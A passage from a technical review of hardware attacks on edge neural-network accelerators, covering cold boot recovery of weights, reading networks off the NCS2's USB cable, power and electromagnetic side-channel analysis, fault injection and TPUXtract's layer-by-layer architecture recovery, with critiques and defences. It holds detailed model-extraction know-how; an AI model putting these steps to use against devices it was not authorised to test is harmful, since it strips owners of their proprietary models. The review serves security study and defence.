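The outputs are probabilities, one for each class. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

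*D* = Σ<sub>i</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub> · ln(*p*<sub>i</sub>/*q*<sub>i</sub>)

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the victim's probability for class *i* and *q*<sub>i</sub> is the copy's. If the victim gives three classes 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the copy gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, *D* is about 0.085. It is zero when the two agree exactly. In a second version of the method, a random half of the weight adjustments is left out at each step, which makes the copy less likely to memorise the few images available.

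The attacker doesn't need the victim's training images. Won and colleagues repaired the CIFAR-10 networks with 5,000 of the original images, then with images from STL-10, another public collection. The table gives the range of relative accuracy drops across the six networks.

| Images used for the repair | Standard distillation | With random omissions |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 from CIFAR-10 | 0.053–0.134 | 0.042–0.109 |
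| 5,000 from STL-10 | 0.032–0.136 | 0.037–0.136 |
| 10,000 from STL-10 | 0.049–0.100 | 0.031–0.082 |

*DeepFreeze* claims a drop of less than 10%, but four of these 36 results exceed it, all for the widest network. On MNIST, a simpler set of handwritten digits, every drop was below 0.04. Won and colleagues also repaired three larger networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18, after retraining public versions of them on the Tiny ImageNet dataset. With 50,000 images, the drops were between 0.03 and 0.10. For these three networks, the attacker needs to recover only the last layers because the others are public.

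A cold boot attack alone requires no queries, but repairing the recovered network by distillation requires the victim's outputs for thousands of images. These outputs must include the probabilities for all classes, while a finished product may show only the most likely class or simply open a gate. An attacker who holds a device that reports the probabilities can collect them within minutes, so this requirement is a serious obstacle only for some products.

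It is also unclear how much the damaged weights contribute to the repaired network. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, a network trained from scratch had a relative accuracy drop of 0.34, compared with 0.036 for the same architecture after distillation. But the network trained from scratch started without the recovered weights and, as far as the description shows, also learned from ordinary labels instead of the victim's probabilities. A fairer comparison would train a randomly initialized network on the victim's probabilities. Some other results for training from scratch, such as a drop of 45.11, are impossible under the paper's definition and may be percentages.

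The repaired copy is also less faithful. The share of adversarial examples that worked on both networks fell to 81.78% for *ε* = 0.01 and 89.20% for *ε* = 0.1. Won and colleagues trained more slowly to bring the weights closer to the originals, which had some success in the first and last layers. In the largest layers, the weights sometimes differed from the originals by more than their own size. Chatterjee concludes that a cold boot attack can regain the network's accuracy but cannot extract the original weights. For a badly damaged copy, the attack therefore achieves task accuracy extraction with some fidelity.

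### Reading the network from the USB cable

Treff avoided memory errors by placing a recording device between the host and the stick. The attack requires no inference, but the attacker has to be present when the host loads the network. The attacker can force the host to load it by restarting the host or unplugging the stick.

Before loading a network, OpenVINO compiles it into a single unencrypted binary message for the Myriad X. The message contains a list of processing stages, followed by all the weights and biases. For a convolution, the list gives the kernel size, the stride, how the image's edges are handled and whether a ReLU follows. It also records where each stage finds its weights and where it puts its results, which reveals how the layers connect. Treff worked out the format from OpenVINO's public source code and from inspecting messages, then wrote a program that turns a message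 back into OpenVINO's two files.

The test used a small MNIST network with two convolutional, two pooling and two fully connected layers. Treff ran the original and the copy on all 70,000 images in the set, and their predictions differed on one. It was a badly written 9 that the original classified as a 4, with probabilities of 49.95% for the 4 and 48.41% for the 9. The copy classified it as a 9 by a similarly narrow margin. Treff attributes the difference to rounding.

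This is almost functionally equivalent extraction, although the copy is not identical to the original file. OpenVINO converts fully connected layers into convolutions, and the copy keeps them in that form. The message also contains the weights as 16-bit numbers, so if the network was trained with 32-bit weights, an attacker does not get their full precision. The stick calculates with 16-bit numbers too, so the attacker still gets the network as the victim's device runs it.

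The thesis says that an eavesdropper can recover the network perfectly, but it reports results for only one network and says that the reconstruction worked for "selected, smaller networks". A larger network mainly makes the message longer. At two bytes per weight, a VGG16 would need about 276 MB, which a recording device could easily store. Unfamiliar layers are a bigger problem, because Treff's summary of the format covers only three types of stage. Someone would have to decode the others, but only once for each version of OpenVINO.

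USB traffic is not strictly a side channel, because the cable carries the network itself. *DeepSteal* (2021) makes this distinction about a similar attack that recovered a network from the unencrypted connection between a computer and its graphics processor. It calls that connection an overt channel and points out that encrypting the traffic would close it. Treff's thesis also examines a true side channel, the stick's power use, which the next section covers.

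### Enclaves, memory clearing and encrypted connections

Won and colleagues told Intel about the cold boot attack in March 2021. Intel recommended running the network in a secure hardware enclave, an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the system. Won and colleagues reply that cheap hosts do not always have one. Even when a host has an enclave, it stops a cold boot attack only if it keeps its data inside the processor or encrypts whatever it writes to main memory.

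An encryption key can be protected by keeping it inside the processor, but a network is usually too large for this. The Raspberry Pi 4's largest cache holds 1 MB, a small fraction of the size of VGG16. On-chip memory is not completely safe either. *SRAM Has No Chill* presents Volt Boot, an attack that uses an external power supply to keep on-chip memory powered while the rest of the chip restarts. The attack recovered data without errors from chips including those in the Raspberry Pi 3 and 4, and it did not require cooling the chip.

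The simpler defence is to clear the main memory at every start. On a board like the Pi, where the attacker cannot remove the memory, this would prevent the attack as Won and colleagues carried it out. But the clearing code has to be stored where the attacker can't change it. The Model B+ loads most of its start-up software from the SD card, so an attacker who swaps the card could also leave out the clearing step. Won and Bhasin therefore recommend combining memory clearing with secure boot, which prevents unauthorised changes to the start-up software. *DeepFreeze* adds that a skilled attacker might still disable the clearing by interfering with the hardware.

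Newer hosts still need such measures. Hackaday's *Cold Boot Attack You Can Do With A Pi* (2024) describes how a hobbyist known as anfractuosity carried out a cold boot attack on a Raspberry Pi 4, using a relay to switch between two USB drives. The demonstration used a test pattern, not a neural network.

Encrypting all main memory would protect the network without relying on the start-up software, provided that the key does not remain in readable form. Isakov and colleagues suggested encrypted memory for edge devices in 2019, but noted that an attacker could still disrupt the device by inserting false memory requests. Another option is to compute directly on encrypted weights, so that the host never decrypts them, but this is much slower.

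None of these measures protects the cable. Even if the host keeps the network in an enclave, it still has to send a readable version to the stick. Encrypting the connection would require a shared key, but the NCS2 receives its firmware from the host over the same cable each time it starts, so anyone recording the traffic could read a secret key stored in that firmware. The host and the stick could instead agree on a new key for each session, which would stop an attacker who only listens. An attacker who can replace the stick with their own device could still receive the network, unless the stick can prove its identity to the host.

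## Power and electromagnetic attacks on the Neural Compute Stick 2

The NCS2 draws its power from the host's USB port, so an attacker can measure its power use on the cable without opening the stick. Treff soldered a small resistor into the power wire of a USB extension cable and recorded the voltage behind it during an inference. At the same time, a probe over the opened stick picked up its electromagnetic emissions. Treff, Tiemann and colleagues (2021) report in *Extracting Machine Learning Models from IoT ML Accelerators*, a poster on the same work, that the oscilloscope cost less than $500. Such signals reveal a network's layers fairly easily, but there is much less evidence that they reveal its weights.

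### Reading the layers from one trace

Treff again used a small MNIST network, with two convolutions each followed by a pooling layer, which shrinks its input by keeping only the largest value in each small block. In the trace of a single inference, each convolution caused a large peak and each pooling layer a small one. The first of the two fully connected layers also stood out. The second was so small that Treff could hardly see it and inferred it from a delay in the pattern that appears when the stick returns its answer to the host.

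Treff matched the peaks to the layers by loading shortened versions of the network and adding one layer at a time. An attacker who doesn't have the network can't do this, but could run other networks on an identical stick to learn what each type of layer looks like in a trace. Treff concludes that an attacker can learn the architecture just by looking at one trace, but the thesis reports no test on a network whose structure was unknown to the person reading the trace, which would be harder.

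The peaks also give only a rough idea of a layer's size. Treff saw a larger peak for the second convolution than for the first and concluded that its kernel was larger. This does not follow, because the number of multiplications also depends on the number of channels and filters. Suppose the first convolution applies 32 filters of size 5×5 to a 28×28 greyscale image. Pooling reduces the 32 resulting channels to 14×14, and the second convolution applies 64 filters of size 5×5. If both convolutions preserve the height and width of their input, the first needs 627,200 multiplications and the second about 10 million, even though their kernels are the same size.

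Treff could not distinguish convolutions from fully connected layers, which OpenVINO converts into convolutions before loading them. The poster lists further details of the layer hyperparameters as work in progress. The attack therefore yields the order of the layers and their approximate sizes, without a list of candidate networks. This is more than the total running time reveals, but not enough to rebuild the architecture.

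### How correlation analysis finds a weight

To recover a weight, an attacker needs many traces and a way to predict how the signal depends on the numbers inside the chip. *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (Jap, Breier and colleagues, 2024), a study based on simulated signals, describes the steps for an 8-bit weight, which has 256 possible values from −128 to 127. The attacker feeds random inputs to the network and records a trace for each. For each possible value and each input, the attacker calculates the product that the chip would have computed if the weight had that value. The predicted signal is the Hamming weight of this product, the number of 1s in its binary form.

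The attacker then compares the predictions for each guess with the signal recorded at the moment of the multiplication. If *h*<sub>j</sub> is the predicted signal for input *j*, *l*<sub>j</sub> is the measured signal, and *h̄* and *l̄* are their averages, Pearson's correlation coefficient is

*r* = Σ<sub>j</sub> (*h*<sub>j</sub> − *h̄*)(*l*<sub>j</sub> − *l̄*) / √( Σ<sub>j</sub> (*h*<sub>j</sub> − *h̄*)² · Σ<sub>j</sub> (*l*<sub>j</sub> − *l̄*)² )

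The coefficient is 1 if the prediction and the measurement rise and fall exactly in step, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The attacker chooses the guess with the largest coefficient, ignoring its sign.

In an invented example, the true weight is 3 and the inputs are 1, 5, 7 and 11. The products are 3, 15, 21 and 33, whose Hamming weights are 2, 4, 3 and 2. Because of noise, the attacker measures 2.1, 3.8, 3.2 and 1.9. The table shows the predicted signals for four guesses of the weight.

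| Guess | Input 1 | Input 5 | Input 7 | Input 11 | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | −0.31 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.98 |

The measurements rule out 2 and 5 but not 6. Doubling a positive number shifts its binary digits one place left without changing the number of 1s, so 3 and 6 lead to the same predictions for every positive input, and more traces of the same kind would not separate them. The attacker can tell them apart at the next step, where the chip adds the product to a running total, because adding 3*x* and adding 6*x* usually give totals with different numbers of 1s.

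The NCS2 calculates with 16-bit floating-point numbers, so a weight could take any of up to 65,536 values. Treff and colleagues propose working on one byte of the product at a time, which keeps the number of guesses small. They confirmed that this works for 32-bit numbers, but on an ARM Cortex-M4, which is a microcontroller rather than a parallel chip.

### What parallel hardware costs the attacker

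Suppose *N* multipliers work at the same moment, so that the probe records only the sum of their signals, and each signal has the variance *σ*², which measures how widely it fluctuates. If the signals are independent, their variances add up to *Nσ*². The correlation between the signal from one multiplier and the total is then

*r* = *σ*² / (*σ* · √(*Nσ*²)) = 1/√*N*

A correct guess must also stand out from the wrong ones. With *n* traces, the coefficient of a wrong guess typically differs from zero by about 1/√*n* by chance. The attacker can recognise the correct guess only if its coefficient, *r*, is several times larger than this, so the number of traces needed grows with 1/*r*². If the correlation falls by a factor of √*N*, the attacker needs about *N* times as many traces.

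Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *TPUXtract*, assume that the Edge TPU has a grid of 64×64 multipliers, which makes *N* 4,096. The correlation would then be 64 times lower than for a single multiplier, and the attacker would need 4,096 times as many traces. CSI NN used about 200 traces per weight on a microcontroller, so the equivalent here would be about 819,000. At 50 inferences a second, collecting them would take about four and a half hours. The attacker can reuse the traces for other weights, so the measurement would be long but possible. Researchers have recovered weights from the graphics processor in Nvidia's Jetson Nano with many millions of traces, as a later section describes.

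The figure of 4,096 does not apply to the NCS2. According to Chatterjee, the Myriad X has 16 vector processors, each of which can work on several numbers at once. If each handled eight, *N* would be 128, and the 200 traces would become 25,600.

The calculation also leaves out measurement noise. If the noise has *q* times the variance of one multiplier's signal, the correlation is 1/√(*N* + *q*). With *q* = 1,000, going from one multiplier to 4,096 lowers the correlation from 0.032 to 0.014, so the attacker needs about five times as many traces rather than 4,096 times as many. Parallelism therefore increases the number of traces by a smaller factor when the measurement is already very noisy, although the attack on the parallel chip always requires more traces in total.

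Independence is also a simplification, because every neuron in a fully connected layer receives the same inputs, and the chip may multiply one input by several neurons' weights at the same moment. These products all depend on the same known input, so several weight guesses can fit the traces, and the attacker may not be able to tell which weight belongs to which neuron.

An attacker who chooses the inputs can reduce the interference. Treff and colleagues suggest varying one input and setting all others to zero. Multiplying a weight by zero always gives zero, so the multiplications for the other inputs no longer add a varying signal. This works directly only for the first layer, because the inputs to later layers are the outputs of earlier ones.

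### The claim to have recovered weights

Won, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021), in *WaC*, announced the first practical electromagnetic attack on the NCS2. In the abstract, they claim that it allows "secret weight recovery from executed models" but give no number of weights or traces. Kurian and colleagues write in their review of earlier attacks that Won and colleagues recovered only a few weights of a binarised network and assumed that the attacker already knew the layer hyperparameters.

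Chatterjee's thesis describes what appears to be an earlier stage of the same work. It dates from April 2021, seven months before Won and colleagues presented *WaC* at a hardware security workshop. The target was a fully connected network with three inputs, ten hidden layers of three neurons each and two outputs. Its weights, inputs and neuron outputs were all −1 or 1. Chatterjee attacked only the first two layers, which contain 18 of the network's 96 weights. Each weight holds one bit, so complete success would have yielded 18 bits.

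Chatterjee removed the stick's casing and heat sink, cooled the chip with a fan and positioned the probe by trial and error. A Raspberry Pi sent the inputs to the stick and signalled the oscilloscope to start and stop recording. The signal was so weak that Chatterjee averaged about a million traces, which reduces random noise by a factor of 1,000. The attack then compared the averages for two inputs. If a neuron's output was 1 for one input and −1 for the other, a difference between the averages revealed when the chip was computing that neuron.

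This comparison located the first and third of the three neurons in the first layer. Chatterjee could not explain why the second did not show up. In the second layer, the first two neurons were clearer than the third.

Chatterjee had to know a neuron's weights already to choose inputs that switch it from 1 to −1, so locating a neuron this way does not recover its weights. An attacker who didn't know the weights could try every possibility, since a neuron with three inputs has only eight possible sets. But a set and its opposite, such as (1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), give opposite outputs for every input. To choose between them, the attacker has to know whether an output of 1 or of −1 causes the stronger signal.

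Chatterjee assumes that 1 produces the stronger signal, but this is doubtful if the stick stores the outputs as standard 16-bit floating-point numbers. In that format, 1 and −1 differ only in the sign bit, which gives 1 a Hamming weight of four and −1 a Hamming weight of five. The model that Chatterjee uses therefore predicts a slightly stronger signal for −1. An attacker who made the wrong assumption would give every weight in the first layer the wrong sign. The one-bit difference may also help explain why the signal was so weak.

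The small network avoids much of the difficulty of parallel hardware, because three neurons with three inputs each need only nine multiplications per layer, but the measurement still took about a million traces. A VGG16 has 138 million weights, each with 16 bits instead of one. *WaC* may well have recovered individual weights from the NCS2, but Chatterjee's results and the summary by Kurian and colleagues do not suggest that the method could copy a network of practical size. Horváth and colleagues leave *WaC* out of their 2024 table of physical attacks on neural networks, which they intended to be complete.

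The Lübeck work is consistent with this more cautious view. Treff could not recover even one weight by statistical analysis of power and electromagnetic traces. The thesis does not establish why, for lack of time, and the poster still describes weight recovery as work in progress. The poster identifies the stick's parallelism as the open problem, since the attacker first has to find the signal of a single operation.

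Treff's equipment may also have been unsuitable for recovering weights. The oscilloscope took at most 100 million samples a second. On a chip running at 500 MHz, for example, that is one sample every five clock cycles, which is enough to see a layer but too few to separate neighbouring multiplications. To position the probe, Treff measured the emissions at 6,240 points and divided the average of each trace by its standard deviation. This ratio counts all variation in the signal as noise, including variation caused by the computation, so it may have favoured positions that reveal little about the weights.

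### A simulated attack on an OpenVINO network

Jap and colleagues simulated their attack and did not test it on the NCS2 or any other processor, so their study does not show that these problems have been overcome. They took an 8-bit version of GoogleNet, an image classifier with about 6.8 million weights and biases, from OpenVINO's public collection and generated the side-channel signal with a program. They report a copy of the network that is almost as accurate as the original. They measured several boards beforehand to choose realistic settings for the simulation, but they don't name the boards. The paper's title mentions OpenVINO, but this doesn't identify the hardware, because OpenVINO runs on ordinary processors as well as on accelerators.

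In the simulation, each bit of a product contributes to the signal, and some bits contribute more than others. For a product with the bits *v*<sub>0</sub>, *v*<sub>1</sub> and so on, the signal is

*L* = Σ<sub>s</sub> *α*<sub>s</sub>*v*<sub>s</sub> + *ε*

where *α*<sub>s</sub> is the contribution of bit *s* and *ε* is random noise. If every *α*<sub>s</sub> is 1, *L* is the Hamming weight plus noise. Jap and colleagues tested three cases. In the first, the contributions are similar, and the attacker predicts the signal from the Hamming weight. In the second, the contributions vary widely, but the attacker still uses the Hamming weight. In the third, they vary just as widely, and the attacker knows each one exactly from earlier measurements.

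Each simulated attack used 100,000 traces to recover one number. The table gives the share of numbers recovered exactly in 250 attempts and the accuracy of the copied GoogleNet on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The original GoogleNet's accuracy was 62.36%.

| Contributions of the bits | Attacker's prediction | Weights correct | Biases correct | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
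| Similar | Hamming weight | 80.7% | 29.6% | 61.36% |
| Very different | Hamming weight | 33.5% | 7.6% | 0.10% |
| Very different | Exact contributions | 46.7% | 100% | 59.29% |

The relative accuracy drop is 1.6% in the first case and 4.9% in the third. In the second, the copy does no better than random guessing among 1,000 classes, which Jap and colleagues attribute to the attacker's poor model of the signal. They expect this case to be rare in practice.

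The biases were probably the main cause of the failure. The average error in the weights was lower in the second case than in the first (1.04 compared with 1.86), but the average error in the biases was about 26,000, compared with 0.19 in the first. In the third case, more than half the weights were wrong, yet the copy worked because all the biases were right. Many small errors in 8-bit weights therefore seem to do little harm, while large errors in the biases can make a network fail.

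The share of correct weights fell from 80.7% in the first case, where the attacker uses the Hamming weight, to 46.7% in the third, where the attacker knows exactly how each bit affects the signal. That knowledge should have increased the share, especially with 100,000 traces and little noise. Jap and colleagues call the result interesting but do not explain it. A possible cause is that, by their description, the attacker in the third case also adds random noise to the predictions, which serves no purpose in a real attack.

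The simulation also assumes that the attacker can isolate each multiplication, which Treff could not do. Its noise has a variance of 0.5. If a product has 16 bits that are equally likely to be 0 or 1, its Hamming weight has a variance of 4, so a correct prediction would have a correlation of about 0.94 with the signal. If 4,095 other multiplications happened at the same time, the correlation would fall to about 0.016. The simulation also uses 8-bit numbers, whereas the NCS2 uses 16-bit ones. The study is useful evidence of how well a copied network tolerates errors in its weights, but it does not show that an attacker can obtain those weights from an NCS2.

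### Making the stick give wrong answers

In *Practical Electromagnetic Fault Injection on Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Bhasin, Jap and colleagues aimed to make the stick misclassify an image. Unlike the attacks above, which use a probe to pick up the chip's emissions without disturbing the computation, fault injection uses a coil next to the chip to emit short, strong electromagnetic pulses that cause errors in the computation.

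Bhasin and colleagues targeted a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. They removed the stick's plastic case and placed the coil at different points on a 7×7 grid over the chip. They wanted to hit the last step of the inference, but the computation's start time varied because of other activity on the host, a Raspberry Pi, so they fired bursts of 50 pulses at different delays to cover the whole inference. In about 10 million attempts, most of the faults were crashes or failures to load the network, but some changed the network's answer.

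They then repeated the successful settings 100 times. The network misclassified the image in 21% of attempts, the system failed in 32%, and the remaining 47% had no useful effect. The 21% rate therefore applies to settings an attacker has already found through a long search, not to a pulse at a random place and time.

Bhasin and colleagues found two kinds of fault that caused misclassification. In the first, a few values in the first fully connected layer became very large. One changed from −1.5 to 2,046, and the network then assigned the image to a wrong class with a probability of 100%. These two values differ in 12 bits when stored as 16-bit floating-point numbers, so the pulse probably disturbed an instruction or a data transfer instead of flipping a single stored bit. The second kind changed many values after the second convolution, by 1.06 on average, and the network then gave a wrong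 class a probability of 34% and the correct one 24%. Other pulses altered about 300 values in the first convolution too slightly to change the classification.

The attacker in this experiment could not choose which wrong class the model would output. The attack may be enough for someone who only wants to make a camera unreliable, but not for someone who wants it to mistake one particular object for another. The attacker also has to keep a coil next to the opened stick while it runs, and roughly one attempt in three causes a system error that the owner might notice.

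Fault injection threatens the correctness of the network's answers, whereas a side-channel attack threatens the secrecy of the network or its inputs. Encrypting the weights or limiting access to the network's files would not stop a pulse from corrupting a calculation. However, an attacker can sometimes learn about a network by comparing its faulty answers with its correct ones. Jap and colleagues mention an earlier attack that recovered exact weights this way, but only for one layer of a network adapted from an existing one. Bhasin and colleagues did not try to recover any weights from the NCS2.

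## Recovering every layer's settings from the Google Edge TPU

Researchers have recovered far more of a network's architecture from Google's Edge TPU than from the NCS2. In TPUXtract, published online in December 2024, Kurian and colleagues at North Carolina State University used the chip's electromagnetic emissions to recover the settings of every layer in 18 networks, with an average accuracy of 99.91%. Unlike the timing attack on the NCS2, their method doesn't need the victim's network to be on a list of candidates. However, it recovers no weights, and the 99.91% figure doesn't cover how the layers connect.

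Kurian and colleagues attacked the Coral Dev Board, Google's single-board computer. They removed its fan and heat sink, placed a probe over the chip and cooled the board with a separate fan. The attacker feeds the victim's network random inputs of the right size and needs only one trace, without seeing the network's outputs.

### How the clock rate fits the advertised speed

Google has not published the internal design of the Edge TPU, so Kurian and colleagues first looked for its clock rate. They scanned the chip's surface and found a strong signal at 500 MHz, above the frequencies that other parts of the board use. To check this, they assumed that the chip has a grid of 64×64 multipliers. If each one performs a multiplication and an addition at every clock tick, the chip performs

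64 · 64 · 2 · 500,000,000 ≈ 4.1 trillion

operations a second, close to the advertised 4 trillion. The grid size comes from Boroumand, Ghose and colleagues (2021), in *Google Neural Network Models for Edge Devices*, and several of that team worked at Google. They give the chip's peak speed as 2 trillion operations a second, which fits the same clock rate if a multiplication and its addition count as one operation.

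Google had already published the 500 MHz clock rate that Kurian and colleagues correctly inferred but describe as undisclosed. Its *Accelerator Module datasheet* (2020), which covers another Coral product with the same chip, lists 500 MHz as the maximum, and its *Manage the PCIe module temperature* gives that rate as the default for several products.

The datasheet also warns engineers that the module draws current in short peaks whose size and shape depend heavily on the neural network it runs. The average is usually below 0.5 amperes, but a peak can reach about 3 amperes. Google gave this advice to help engineers design power supplies, but the same variation makes the attack possible, because the module's emissions change with its current.

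### 5,528 possible settings for one layer

Kurian and colleagues consider four types of layer: ordinary convolutions, fully connected layers, pooling layers and depthwise convolutions, which apply a separate filter to each channel. The table shows how many combinations of settings they list for each type.

| Layer type | Combinations | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 9 filter counts × 6 kernel sizes × 2 activation functions × 2 strides × 2 kinds of padding | 432 |
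| Depthwise convolution | 6 kernel sizes × 2 activation functions × 2 strides × 2 kinds of padding | 48 |
| Pooling | 6 sizes × 2 types × 2 strides × 2 kinds of padding | 48 |
| Fully connected | 1,000 neuron counts × 5 activation functions | 5,000 |

The total is 432 + 48 + 48 + 5,000 = 5,528. The filter counts are the powers of two from 8 to 2,048, and the kernel sizes run from 2×2 to 7×7. The padding setting determines whether the chip adds a border around the input to keep the output from shrinking. The two activation functions for convolutions are ReLU and ReLU6, which is a ReLU capped at 6.

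Fully connected layers account for 90% of the possibilities, although most image-recognition networks have only one or a few of these layers. Kurian and colleagues give the total as 5,530 elsewhere in the paper, probably because they also count one template for each of the two special layers described below.

### Why not train a classifier in advance?

Many earlier attacks on other chips trained a classifier to recognise layers from their traces. The attacker records traces of known layers, labels them with their settings and trains the classifier on them before attacking the victim. For the first layer of a network on the Edge TPU, the classifier would need 5,528 classes, one for each combination of settings.

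The second layer is harder to recover because its trace also depends on the first. Kurian and colleagues compared identical pooling layers in two networks, one following a convolution with 8 filters and the other following a convolution with 32. The second pooling layer therefore had four times as many channels to process, and its trace looked very different. If every combination of first and second layer needs its own class, the number of classes is the square of 5,528, or about 30.6 million. Kurian and colleagues round 5,528 to 5,000 and get 25 million. By the same reasoning, the third layer would need more than 100 billion classes.

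These figures overstate the problem, because many different first layers produce an output of the same size. For a 224×224 image, the 432 convolutions in the table produce only 99 different output sizes. If the previous layer affects a layer's trace only by setting the size of its input, a classifier for layers that follow one of these convolutions would need about 547,000 classes instead of millions.

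The number of classes also stops multiplying with depth, because in a network of convolutions and pooling layers, the input to a later layer can have at most 224 different heights and about nine different channel counts. That makes about 2,000 input sizes, or about 11 million classes. Recording one trace per class would still take about 230 days at the speed Kurian and colleagues report for their templates, and training a classifier usually requires many examples per class. Their conclusion that training in advance is impractical is therefore reasonable, even though the number of classes grows more slowly than they claim.

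### Recovering one layer at a time

TPUXtract avoids the problem by making its templates during the attack. The attacker builds 5,528 one-layer networks, runs each on an Edge TPU and records its trace. The network whose trace best matches the start of the victim's trace gives the settings of layer 1. The attacker then builds 5,528 two-layer networks that all begin with this layer and differ only in the second, and repeats the comparison to identify layer 2. Continuing this way for *K* layers takes 5,528 · *K* templates, or about 155,000 for a network of 28 layers.

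The first layers of each template have the same settings as the victim's, so the next layer receives an input of the right size. The input's values differ because the attacker does not know the victim's weights. The attack still works, which suggests that the shape of the trace depends much more on a layer's settings than on the numbers it processes.

The attacker does not know exactly where a layer begins in the victim's trace, so TPUXtract slides each template along the trace one sample at a time. At every position it calculates Pearson's correlation coefficient, the measure described in the previous section. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the correlation of template *x* with the part of the trace that starts at sample *y*, the attacker looks for

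(*x̂*, *ŷ*) = arg max<sub>x,y</sub> *r*(*x*, *y*)

The highest correlation gives both the layer's settings, *x̂*, and its starting point, *ŷ*.

In an invented example, the victim's trace is 2, 4, 8, 5, 3. Template A is 1, 3, 2 and template B is 2, 1, 3. Each template can be placed at three positions along the trace.

| Template | Start at sample 1 | Start at sample 2 | Start at sample 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
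| A | 0.33 | 0.96 | −0.60 |
| B | 0.65 | −0.72 | −0.40 |

The highest value is 0.96, so the attacker concludes that the layer has the settings of template A and starts at the second sample. An attacker who compared the templates only at the first sample would have wrongly chosen B.

TPUXtract starts its search where the signal first reaches 80% of its maximum, because the trace begins with a weaker section in which the chip converts the input to 8-bit numbers. After each layer, it looks for another only if more than 5,000 samples remain.

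### The first two layers of MobileNet V1

Kurian and colleagues illustrate the method with MobileNet V1, a small image classifier designed for phones. For the first layer, the best match was a convolution with 8 filters, a 3×3 kernel, a stride of 2, ReLU6 and padding, and it fitted best at the very start of the trace. The correlation rose and fell repeatedly as the template moved along the trace, which the researchers attribute to the chip repeating the same calculation on successive batches of pixels.

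They then fixed this layer and built the templates for the second. The best match was a depthwise convolution with a 3×3 kernel, a stride of 1, ReLU6 and padding. It began 72 samples after the first layer ended. At 1.25 billion samples a second, that is about 58 nanoseconds, or 29 clock ticks. Both results were correct.

The standard MobileNet V1 has 32 filters in its first layer, so a version with 8 is probably the narrowest published variant. The short traces also suggest small networks or small images. Kurian and colleagues write that a layer typically takes 6,000 to 10,000 samples, or about 5 to 8 microseconds. Google's datasheet lists the time for one inference of the later MobileNet V2 as 2.4 milliseconds at 500 MHz and 7.1 milliseconds at 125 MHz. If only the computing time depends on the clock, the chip computes for about 1.6 milliseconds at 500 MHz, or 25 microseconds for each of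 the network's 63 layers. This is at least three times the typical length in the paper. Larger versions would need longer traces, but wouldn't necessarily be harder to recover.

### Results on 18 networks

Kurian and colleagues tested TPUXtract on 18 public networks prepared for the Edge TPU. Eight classify images, three detect objects, four divide an image into regions and three estimate a person's pose. The attack recovered every setting in 14 of them. Its accuracy was slightly lower on the other four: EfficientNet-EdgeTPU (99.68%), MobileNet V2 (99.67%), ResNet-50 (99.4%) and a U-Net based on MobileNet V2 (99.7%).

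Kurian and colleagues calculate accuracy by counting the changes needed to turn the recovered sequence of settings into the true one, dividing by the length of the true sequence and subtracting the result from 1. One of MobileNet V2's 308 settings was wrong, an error rate of 0.32%. The rates for the other three networks together correspond to about four more errors, so TPUXtract probably made only five in total.

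The error in MobileNet V2 was small. TPUXtract identified a fully connected layer of 965 neurons as having 963. A mistake there is not surprising, because the number of neurons has more closely spaced values than any other setting.

Kurian and colleagues also report that an error in one layer did not affect the layers after it. This may be true of the errors they encountered, since the fully connected layer in MobileNet V2 comes at the end of the network, where an error can't do much harm. But it is unlikely to hold in general, because their own comparison of the two pooling layers shows that the wrong number of filters in one layer changes the trace of the next. They suggest detecting serious errors by checking whether the best correlation falls below a threshold. If it does, the attacker can go back and try another match.

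The paper doesn't explain how the attack distinguishes ReLU from ReLU6. ReLU6 only adds an upper limit and requires almost the same amount of computation, so their traces should differ very little.

### Days of measurement

Each layer takes about three hours, with 2 hours 45 minutes spent recording the templates and 15 minutes spent matching them. The table shows the resulting times for four of the networks.

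| Network | Layers | Accuracy | Time at three hours a layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet V1 | 28 | 100% | 3.5 days |
| MobileNet V2 | 63 | 99.67% | 7.9 days |
| ResNet-50 | 75 | 99.4% | 9.4 days |
| EfficientDet-Lite0 | 242 | 100% | 30.3 days |

The estimate for EfficientDet-Lite0 may be too low. Three hours per layer allows about 1.8 seconds for each template, but the templates for its last layers are networks of more than 200 layers, which take longer to compile and load. Kurian and colleagues give only one figure for all layers.

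An attacker could also save time by trying the likely settings first. Kurian and colleagues point out that a network never starts with a pooling layer and rarely has two in a row, and that many networks repeat the same pattern of layers. Leaving out fully connected layers until the end would reduce the number of templates from 5,528 to 528. At the same speed, a layer would take about 17 minutes and a 242-layer network about three days. Kurian and colleagues did not test this shortcut, but the attack clearly does not have to take a month.

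### Settings missing from the search

The published list of settings cannot be the one that produced these results, because it has no 1×1 kernels, which all the MobileNets and ResNet-50 use. In MobileNet V1, a 1×1 convolution follows every depthwise convolution, so the list lacks the kernel size needed for the third layer, immediately after the two layers that Kurian and colleagues use as their example. Each standard block of ResNet-50 contains two 1×1 convolutions and one 3×3.

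The list includes every filter count used in ResNet-50 (64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048), but MobileNet V2 has layers with 24, 96 and 160 filters, which are not powers of two and are not on the list. MobileNet V2 also has convolutions without an activation function, an option the list also omits.

Kurian and colleagues describe the listed settings as common ones and write that the method can accommodate others. They do not say whether they added any for the 18 networks, but they probably did, because 100% accuracy on MobileNet V1 would otherwise be impossible. One of their examples also uses a pooling size of 10, although the list stops at 7.

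A longer list would make the attack slower. If the attacker adds 1×1 kernels and allows every multiple of 8 up to 2,048 as a filter count, there are 256 filter counts and 7 kernel sizes, which make 256 · 7 · 2 · 2 · 2 = 14,336 possible convolutions instead of 432. The total rises to 19,432, and a layer would take about ten and a half hours instead of three. The attack might also make more mistakes, because with more filter counts, more templates look alike. The 99.91% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which settings the search included. If Kurian and colleagues added only the values that occur in the 18 networks, the task was easier than it would be for a network with unknown settings.

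### Finding the connections between layers

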